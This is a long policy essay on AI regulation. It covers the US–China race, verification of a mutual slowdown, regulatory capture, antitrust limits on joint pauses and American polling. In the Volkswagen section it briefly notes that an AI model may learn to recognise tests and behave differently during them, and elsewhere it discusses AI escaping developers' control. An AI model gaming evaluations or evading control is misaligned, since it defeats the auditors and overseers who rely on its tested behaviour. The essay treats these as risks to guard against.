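The figures are old for this field, and a gap in scores is different from a gap in time. Scores on an easy test converge when both countries approach full marks. Broadly, China has since matched each American model within months but has not caught up, because the Americans have moved on by then. Abiri's evidence shows that any particular capability soon spreads, but not that the lead disappears.

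The spread of capabilities is still an argument against racing. If Chinese labs can reproduce an American breakthrough about six months later, faster American progress also gives China dangerous capabilities sooner. Since most leading Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to download, criminals may get those capabilities too.

Abiri's second point, that good rules can slow development only a little, is true of some rules but not others. He compares AI with the car industry, where he says environmental standards helped to create Tesla and BYD. Reporting an incident takes staff time but doesn't delay a training run for long, so the China objection is weak against disclosure rules. A limit on the pace of development slows developers by design, however well it is drafted.

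The best reply to Abiri is that a short lead could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast that a century of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" unless countries agree to slow down. If one country's AI speeds up progress tenfold, and its rival's does the same 6.5 months later, the leader will by then have made more than five years' worth of progress at the old pace. Abiri accepts that racing might be rational if a year's lead brought decisive advantages.

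Five years of progress might still not produce a usable military advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. New weapons also take time to build and test. But a rival that feared losing its ability to retaliate might attack before the leader was ready, so even a false belief in a decisive lead could be dangerous.

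Recursive self-improvement also makes racing more dangerous, because developers would have less time to notice that a system was escaping their control. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country could win the race and then lose power to its own AI. Aschenbrenner, who wants America to win, agrees that a tight race through this period would be the most dangerous kind. He values each month of lead partly because it gives the leader time to be careful. This is a good argument for building a lead, but only if the leader is willing to use some of that time for safety.

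How much of the lead to give up depends on two judgements that benchmarks can't settle: how much a slowdown would reduce the risk of human extinction, and how bad Chinese dominance would be by comparison. Suppose a slowdown made Chinese dominance 20 percentage points more likely. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be a tenth as bad as extinction should accept the slowdown if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than two points. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad, which is close to what Bessent's words imply, should accept it only if it cuts that risk by more than 20 points.

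The objection has one more argument on its side. The leading Chinese developers scored below OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Future of Life Institute's index. If they really are less careful, and not just less open, letting them take the lead could increase the risk of a catastrophe as well as China's power. This supports keeping American labs ahead, though not by any particular distance. (American voters have their own views on the choice between safety and the lead, which polls have measured.)

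### What a mutual slowdown would need

If both countries agreed to slow down, each would want to know that the other was complying. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor even the military understanding. A slowdown would need more than that, and only some of the parts exist:

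| What the two countries would need | What exists so far |
|---|---|
| A shared measure of the thing they are limiting | A plan to exchange testing practices, but no agreed threshold |
| A record of where advanced chips are | American export licences, which do not cover chips made in China |
| A way to see what large computers are doing | Embedded evaluators at some American labs, who do not report to China |
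| A way to raise suspicions quickly | An agreed channel for AI incidents, which was not designed for accusations of cheating |
| A response to cheating | No announced agreement |

The third row is probably the hardest. Large data centres are difficult to hide because they use a lot of electricity, but from outside, a computer that trains a new model looks much like one that serves customers. An inspector who could tell the difference might also learn trade secrets. American officials who accuse Chinese companies of copying would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors at Anthropic, and China has the same reason to keep Americans out of DeepSeek. Each country could instead let inspectors check sealed records of how its chips were used, if engineers can make such records hard to fake. China's move to its own chips makes this harder, because the United States could not build the recording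 equipment into them.

The American lead makes perfect verification less necessary. If American labs went at half speed while Chinese labs secretly continued at full speed, China would need about 13 months to erase a 6.5-month lead, which would give American inspectors about a year to discover the cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, too, an agreement can survive some delay in detection. But China has no lead to protect it, and American cheating would put it further behind from the first day, so it has more reason to insist on inspections. And if AI is already speeding up its own development, a few months of undetected cheating could let either side pull far ahead.

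## Whether regulation would protect the largest companies

Opponents also worry that American rules would reduce competition at home. A developer that has to write risk assessments, hire auditors and report incidents pays much the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose this costs $20 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*), so it would spend 0.03 percent of that on compliance. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40 percent, and would probably give up or sell itself to a larger company. Fewer companies would then control the technology, and some critics suspect that the largest developers want rules for this reason.

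David Sacks has made the accusation for more than a year. In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser, he said Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. An admiring Freedom Bunker article, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), quotes his remarks from August 2026. He called the regulator that Amodei and Hassabis favour a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and said drug and aircraft regulators take years to approve new products.

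Amodei replied that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. These exemptions answer Sacks's complaint about makers of small custom models, but they don't help a company that is trying to reach the frontier. Computing power, though, is a much bigger obstacle for such a company than paperwork. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) puts the industry's capital spending at about $450 billion in 2025 and $700 to $870 billion this year. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford $20 million for compliance. Sacks says that OpenAI and Anthropic already have a duopoly at the frontier, so it arose without a federal licensing law, though a bad law could help preserve it.

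People on the left share the worry about who writes the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objects to rules from "a small group of commercially aligned companies". Such rules could hurt his own company and benefit Anthropic.

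Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judges that Amodei and Clark are sincere, but that doesn't settle whether regulation would benefit Anthropic. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both liked laws that closed bars on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they sold more. According to Karpf, Anthropic is both Baptist and bootlegger, with moral and commercial reasons to support regulation.

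The objection is strongest for open-weight models. Anthropic can switch off a dangerous model on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. A cautious regulator might therefore refuse to approve any open-weight model near the frontier, which would remove some of the cheapest competition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to letting drug companies design an approval process so costly that it keeps out generics. But because an irreversible release can be dangerous, the same rule could protect the public as well as the largest companies.

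### A regulator that can block models

The Commerce Department's restriction on Anthropic in June 2026 gives some support to the Cato Institute's fear that officials would misuse a power to block models. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of Congress from both parties questioned the restriction's legal basis and that a legal technology firm sued. When the department lifted the restriction, it reserved the right to reconsider.

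Marc Andreessen says that officials in the Biden administration told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government", and advised him not to fund AI start-ups. This is his own account, partly paraphrased, and he invests in start-ups. But Sacks has a similar fear about concentration, and says frontier AI is too powerful to centralise.

The June episode supports arguments both for and against a new law, because it shows that officials will use a power to block models and that they already have one with few limits. A statute could require them to apply published criteria, give written reasons, lift a block after a fixed time unless they renewed it, and defend it quickly in court. Such a law would have given Anthropic more protection than it had in June. A statute that gave officials a new power without these limits would increase the danger.

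Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) warns against giving an AI regulator the kind of power the Civil Aeronautics Board had over American airlines. The board controlled routes and fares, and it kept newcomers out by deciding whether the market needed them. It approved no new major carrier in 40 years. Congress ended those controls in 1978, and many new airlines soon started flying. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which asked only whether newcomers could fly safely, kept its safety rules throughout.

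### What privacy law did to small companies

The best-studied recent example is the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that about a third of the apps left the store because of the law, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Because the law affected so much of the market at once, their estimates depend heavily on comparing the market before and after the law took effect.

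Jian Jia and colleagues compared investment in young technology companies in Europe and the United States. In the first version of their study, from 2018, European companies received about 18 percent fewer deals each week after the law took effect, and the average deal was 40 percent smaller. The American comparison helps separate the law's effect from worldwide trends, but the study covered only the first few months.

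Garrett Johnson and colleagues studied more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers, and a standard measure of market concentration among suppliers had risen by 17 percent. Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

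These studies are good evidence that a broad law can hurt small companies and help large ones, at least for a time. None of them measured the value of the privacy the law protected, so they do not show that it was a mistake. The comparison with AI is weak in one respect, because the privacy law applied directly to small app makers, while most proposals to regulate frontier AI exempt them.

The exemption may protect smaller developers less than it seems to, though. Websites probably dropped smaller suppliers partly because the large ones looked legally safer. A hospital or bank might likewise prefer an AI model that a regulator had tested, even if the law allowed untested models from start-ups. Regulators could reduce this advantage by letting smaller developers opt into the same tests at little or no cost.

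### What drug approval costs and prevents

Sacks's claim about queues is easiest to check for medicines. In 1962, Congress began requiring companies to prove that a new drug works, in addition to proving that it is safe. It acted after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Few of them were American, because a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve the drug. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law. Other researchers noted that the number also fell in Britain, so American law cannot explain the whole decline.

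Waiting times depend partly on how many reviewers the regulator has. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more staff, in exchange for committing to review deadlines, and reviews became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner and lost at most about 56,000 from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. Sacks is right that delay can kill, but a well-staffed regulator can shorten the delay without giving up the tests.

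Deadlines also carry risks. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of their data. If the finding is right, an overloaded AI regulator with a strict deadline might also approve models it should have examined for longer.

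Drug approval requirements have not eliminated small companies. Many biotechnology firms start with one promising drug, and investors pay for its trials because approval would make it valuable. But these firms often sell the drug or the whole business to a larger company, so approval requirements can allow newcomers to start and still favour big companies in the end.

AI differs from medicine in two ways. A drug stays the same after approval, while developers change their models every few weeks. A drug trial can also count how many patients recover or die, but there is no agreed way to measure the chance that a model will escape human control. A regulator that copied the FDA before such a measure existed could delay new models without preventing much harm.

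### Aircraft, cars and the companies that test themselves

The FAA lets aircraft makers choose some of their own employees to check designs on its behalf. This saves public money and uses engineers who know the aircraft, but their employer wants to sell it. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, because a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had been hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model, and it later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the system.

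A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that 39 percent of the delegated inspectors who answered a 2016 Boeing survey had felt undue pressure. Embedded evaluators could come under similar pressure if the AI developer paid them. The case also supports the fourth premise, that competition can weaken precautions, and shows that an existing regulator may fail to prevent this.

Flying is still very safe despite the failures in certifying the 737 MAX, and the FAA kept the plane grounded for 20 months after the second crash. But aviation regulators had decades of crash investigations to learn from, and a crash could kill only the people on board and those it hit on the ground. An AI regulator would have far less experience, and the worst kind of accident might leave it no chance to correct its mistakes.

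Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows how rivals can profit when tests are easy to cheat. From 2008 to 2015, its diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and made the engine run cleaner during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal American limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered this by testing cars on ordinary roads. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, published by If Anyone Builds It, a site that campaigns against building superintelligence, argues that cutting corners often helps companies compete. Volkswagen's case supports this, since the fraud went undetected for years and, although the scandal cost the company more than €30 billion, it sold more vehicles than any other carmaker in 2016.

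Two companies are too few to show how often companies benefit from cheating, and the site picked examples that suited its argument. The comparison with AI is useful mainly as a warning about tests. An AI model may learn to recognise a test without anyone at the company wanting it to, whereas a car does so only if someone has programmed it to. Auditors therefore need to see how a model behaves in real use, just as the researchers had to drive the cars.

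### Nuclear companies that inspect one another

The American nuclear industry is the most hopeful example of rivals working together on safety. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute sends teams that include engineers from other companies to inspect and grade each plant. It shares the grades privately with the heads of all the companies, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in the 1990s, called the companies "hostages of each other" because another accident anywhere could have ruined them all.

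Peer pressure from the institute seems to have needed the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute then pressed the owner to change its management, and top executives left.

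AI companies face some of the same danger, since a catastrophe at one could bring strict laws or public anger on all of them. But most of the nuclear companies had regional monopolies, so an engineer could explain a safety method to a company in another state without his employer losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and an engineer from one could learn valuable secrets while inspecting the other. Independent inspectors would avoid this problem, though the developers would lose the expertise of each other's staff.

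Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, supports early disclosure rules partly because he wants to avoid the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that he thinks held back nuclear power.

### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

A developer can slow down alone without breaking antitrust law, but if it agrees with a rival to slow down, both may violate the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But they treat some agreements, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause this way.

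Safety may be no defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might treat a monitored AI pause more leniently because its purpose is to prevent a catastrophe. But companies that lost in court could owe three times the damage they had caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government approved the pause.

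The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. Felstead sees little risk if each lab decides for itself whether to pause under public pressure. The risk is higher if each lab signs its own contract with the same auditor, who tells them when to pause, and highest if the labs commit to one another. Firm commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also give a prosecutor better evidence of an agreement.

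The safest design might still do some good. American law generally lets competitors react to each other's public conduct, provided they don't agree on how to react. Outside evaluators who published each lab's progress could therefore support the kind of mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's September model. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that embedding evaluators doesn't require competitors to coordinate.

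American law gives companies more room to research safety together than to agree on delays. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research, and companies that have notified the government are liable only for actual damages. Companies may also lobby together for a law. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that rivals could normally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that the same approach could cover AI safety, but not necessarily agreements on the pace of development or release dates. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024 and had not replaced them when AI Central published *The “Safety” Cartel*.

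European Union law has a similar ban, but companies can defend any kind of agreement by showing that it brings real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because this would reduce pollution. Joint research by competitors is also automatically exempt in many cases if their combined market share is at most 25 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably exceed that limit together, so they would have to justify each joint project.

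Regulators have good reason to check what "safety cooperation" means in practice. In 1969 American carmakers settled a case in which the government accused them of using joint research to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could likewise agree on a low safety standard and present it as cooperation.

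### The exemptions that companies have sought

The AI companies disagree about whether they need an exemption. Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI's talks with Anthropic and Google did not require one, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The companies may want different things, since sharing a warning about a dangerous model is much easier to defend than agreeing when to train the next one.

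Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrower exemption. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, says it would cover information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take data. Bloomberg also reported in September that the proposal had become part of a defence bill. An exemption for sharing information would not by itself protect an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

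Officials from both parties are sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under President Biden, says that the law already allows genuine work on safety. Felstead does not want a general exemption either. He points out that if Congress required developers to stop at certain thresholds, they would be obeying a law and not conspiring.

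Sacks told Amodei and Altman that they could avoid superintelligence if they would simply "agree not to build it", but in the same post he accused them of wanting a cartel. Such an agreement could be illegal without government approval. Each company could legally slow down on its own, but in Gan's model a lab acting alone achieves far less than a common rule would.

### Protecting the rules from capture

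The simplest protection for start-ups is a threshold below which the rules do not apply. Each kind has gaps:

| Threshold | Whom it spares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Companies with few sales | A rich developer that hasn't started selling |
| Computing power used for training | Developers of smaller models | A dangerous model that needed little computing power |
| Measured capability | Developers of weaker models | Abilities that the tests fail to find |

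*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that bases a company's duties on what its systems can do. This approach matches duties to the danger most closely, but it requires better tests of those systems than other approaches do. Any threshold can also discourage growth. In France, where several labour rules begin at 50 employees, an unusually large number of companies have 49. Duties that increased gradually would reduce this problem.

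Independent funding can make auditors more honest. In Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants that had to pay for pollution audits. For about half of the plants, the researchers chose the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their results. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the funding alone achieved, and frontier models are harder to check than chimneys.

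An AI law could copy this arrangement by charging all frontier developers a fee and letting a public body choose their auditors. Anthropic is instead paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. The article also criticises METR's indirect links to Anthropic through a donor, but notes that METR says it takes no money from AI companies. A large payment from the company under review seems a more serious conflict of interest than an indirect link through a donor.

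Regulators also need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for frontier developers. A regulator's employee who hopes to return to a developer may treat it gently. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. A rule could make staff wait a year or two before joining a company they had regulated, and keep new recruits away from decisions about their former employers. If the wait is too long, few experts will take the job.

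Townhall prefers legal liability to audits, because a company's liability grows with the harm its products do. Liability would suit small companies better than audits, but a start-up that caused billions of dollars in damage would go bankrupt before it could pay. Compulsory insurance would help cover the damage, though its price could become another barrier to entry.

### OpenAI's blueprint as a test

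OpenAI published a proposal for federal law, "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", on 2 June 2026. It would give the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department that tests models. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint that shares its title, goes through it provision by provision. Her findings match several of the risks above:

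| Question | The blueprint's answer |
|---|---|
| Which developers must comply? | The most capable ones, with no definite threshold |
| Who pays the auditors? | The developers they audit |
| Who designs the tests? | CAISI, together with the developers |
| What if CAISI finds a serious danger? | It recommends changes but cannot block release |
| What if CAISI misses its deadline? | The developer may release the model anyway |
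| May staff move between CAISI and developers? | Yes, with no waiting period |

Sacks's objection applies to only part of the blueprint. Khan says the audits and tests could act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up that reaches the frontier, and nobody can say how much they would cost it until Congress sets the threshold and decides who pays. But a regulator that cannot block a model could hardly create the long queues Sacks fears. The greater danger is that regulatory capture could make the rules too weak, rather than too expensive, because OpenAI would help write the tests, pay its own auditor and still decide whether to release its models.

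The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI had working tests, nothing would be ready to replace the state protections. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI was ready. Khan would also replace automatic release after a missed deadline with a limited extension, or give CAISI enough money to meet its deadlines.

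OpenAI has reasonable arguments for some of these choices. Denying CAISI a veto keeps one official from controlling what companies may publish, an abuse that critics of blocking powers fear. The blueprint also protects whistleblowers and rejects blanket immunity from lawsuits. Khan thinks disclosure and liability could work for most risks, but neither can undo a catastrophe. Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would let the government block or withdraw a model. It therefore offers more protection against a dangerous release but less against a hostile administration.

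Khan's most practical suggestion is that the government could test the models itself. There are only about five frontier developers, so it may not need a new industry of private auditors, and it would not depend on fees from the companies. But CAISI, the government's AI testing center, is part of the same department that restricted Anthropic's models in June, so Congress would have to protect its tests from political pressure as well as from the companies.

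## What opinion polls show

In national polls, most Americans want a law that restrains AI developers. Their support matters because such a law has to pass elected legislatures. Polls are good evidence of what the public would accept, but not of how dangerous AI is or whether a rule would work, because few respondents know anything about unreleased models.

The polls vary in quality. Pew Research Center, the AP-NORC Center and the Annenberg Public Policy Center recruit people at random. Cheaper polls use opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to answer surveys online, often for small rewards. Some sponsors also take a side in the debate. The AI Policy Institute, for example, favours tighter rules.

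### Before and after the summer's incidents

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, 38 percent were more concerned than excited. That figure was 52 percent in August 2023 and again in June 2026, when 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

The summer's incidents seem to have changed opinion very little. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63 percent. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a share of 64 percent from an AP-NORC poll that asked 2,140 adults much the same question on 24–28 September.

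Other pollsters repeated questions they had asked before. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) covers a March poll by Quinnipiac University, which published a second poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 30 September. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* describes a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters, that ended on 5 October. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found the largest change in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

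| View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk (Reuters/Ipsos) | About 62%, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 |
| AI needs more regulation (Navigator) | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 |

Opinion can change faster on issues that affect people's own area. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares about 1,300 adults in February and March with a nearly identical group in June and July. Opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49 to 61 percent. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65 to 68 percent, a change that could be due to chance. The second round ended two days before OpenAI told the public about its part in the Hugging Face attack.

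### Standards, a pause or a ban

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) makes the most direct comparison. On 10 and 11 June, the institute asked 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels to choose between pairs of policies. Under "no regulation", only users would answer for illegal activity. Under "guardrails", developers would have to take safety and security measures, including some against bioweapons and loss of human control. The "ban", which is closer to what most people call a pause, would make it illegal "for the time being" to build more powerful systems, until research showed they would be safe.

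| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | Guardrails, 78% to 8% |
| Guardrails or a temporary ban | Guardrails, 66% to 21% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | Temporary ban, 63% to 17% |

A campaigner for a ban could truthfully say that 63 percent of voters chose one, and an opponent could truthfully say that only 21 percent did. Most of the 63 percent seem to want some kind of rule, preferably one milder than a ban.

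Quinnipiac's September poll let respondents choose slowing AI development as an alternative to stopping it. According to Quinnipiac's release and El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, 47 percent wanted them to slow down for the same reason, 14 percent preferred the present pace, and 5 percent preferred a faster one.

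Whether to ban superintelligence permanently, as Senator Sanders proposes, is a separate question. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all. That is a much smaller majority than the 82 percent in the AI Policy Institute's poll who agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them".

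### How wording changes the answers

The AI Policy Institute says it paired each option with its strongest objection, but the full questions in its *AI Toplines* (2026) show that it often didn't. Voters chose guardrails over no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, but the question didn't mention cost, red tape or slower progress. When the institute did state objections, support for its proposals ranged from 55 percent for shared safety standards with other countries to 71 percent for compulsory safety tests before release. Government testing for national security risks got 59 percent.

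The same voters were most likely to agree with proposals that mentioned no drawback, such as a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems (86 percent). Such agreement is weak evidence of support, because some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement and an off switch is hard to oppose when no drawback is mentioned.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) has some of the highest figures for public support of AI safeguards. In its survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, 89 percent favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80 percent favoured letting the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. But only 49 percent of the same respondents thought the government should have the final say if it disagreed with a company about safety, while 16 percent chose the companies and 35 percent were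 not sure. Many people who support a blocking power in principle apparently hesitate to give the government the final say in a dispute.

Questions about extinction vary even more. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June.

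| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival (Quinnipiac) | 73% |
| AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk (Reuters/Ipsos) | 62% |
| The growth of AI carries a high risk of human extinction (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 33% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI (The Argument) | 27% |

The samples differ, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of 46 points. People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, so the 73 percent figure is not a forecast.

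Polls on preemption also appear to contradict each other. In an April memo, Public Citizen (2026), a group that campaigns for regulation, says voters trust states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. Yet Annenberg found in February and March that 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15 percent wanted the states to, with a third unsure. People may think the federal government should regulate AI and still doubt that it will do it well. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 16 percent would stop states from regulating AI now, and another 50 percent would let states regulate it only until Congress passes a law. A federal law that replaced state rules might therefore have the support of more than 16 percent.

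Many respondents have also thought little about the questions they are answering. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56 percent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. In Annenberg's summer survey, 24 percent had heard little or nothing about AI. Annenberg also compared the same people's answers four months apart. For AI's effect on the country, the correlation was 0.64, where 1 means that people's relative positions stayed the same and 0 means that the first answer didn't help predict the second. Most people seem to have real but not very firm opinions.

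One remedy is to inform people before questioning them. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents about AI's benefits and the concerns about it before asking for their views. Answers given this way are better considered, but they show what people think after reading a briefing that most voters haven't read.

### Party, age and sex

The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible", but other pollsters have found larger ones:

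| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can control it (AI Policy Institute, June) | 84% | 83% |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov (2026), May–June) | 71% | 66% |
| AI needs more regulation (Navigator, October) | 74% | 61% |
| AI needs stricter government regulation (Reuters/Ipsos, October) | 80% | 61% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | 54% |
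| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, June–July) | 80% | 58% |

A majority of Republicans agree in every row, which is unusual for a question about regulating business. The last row partly measures opinion of a government that Trump leads, so some Republicans who want rules may be reluctant to criticise him. The gap between the parties on the speed of development was much wider in September than in early summer. Trump opposed a slowdown between the two polls, which may have divided the parties, but the two figures come from different pollsters. Only 49 percent of Republicans backed shared safety standards with other countries in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

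In the same poll, 65 percent of women were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, compared with 47 percent of men.

Polls conflict on whether older or younger people are more worried about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. YouGov, which also uses an opt-in panel, found that adults under 45 were more likely than older people to think the pace of AI development was about right. Polls that recruit at random found more concern among younger people. Annenberg found that 47 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and over. In the ABC poll, 65 percent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those 40 and over. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans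 say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the AP-NORC survey.

The questions differ, but the randomly recruited samples are probably the better guide to young people's views. Pew reported in 2024 that opt-in surveys are especially unreliable for this age group, because some respondents click through without reading. In one opt-in survey, 12 percent of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The AI Policy Institute gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

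### When the price is the lead over China

Most Americans put AI safety ahead of keeping the lead over China when pollsters ask them to choose. On 3–7 April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they would accept stricter rules even if these might give China the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority would, and that more Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them, but it gives no percentages. In a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters (Fox News, 2025), about eight in ten preferred a careful approach over moving fast to stay ahead of China. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81 percent put safety ahead of leading the race to innovate.

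Voters also care about the AI race. Quinnipiac found that 69 percent thought it important to compete with China on AI, and Change Research found in 2025 that a majority favored keeping America's lead. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half called competition with China extremely or very important, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

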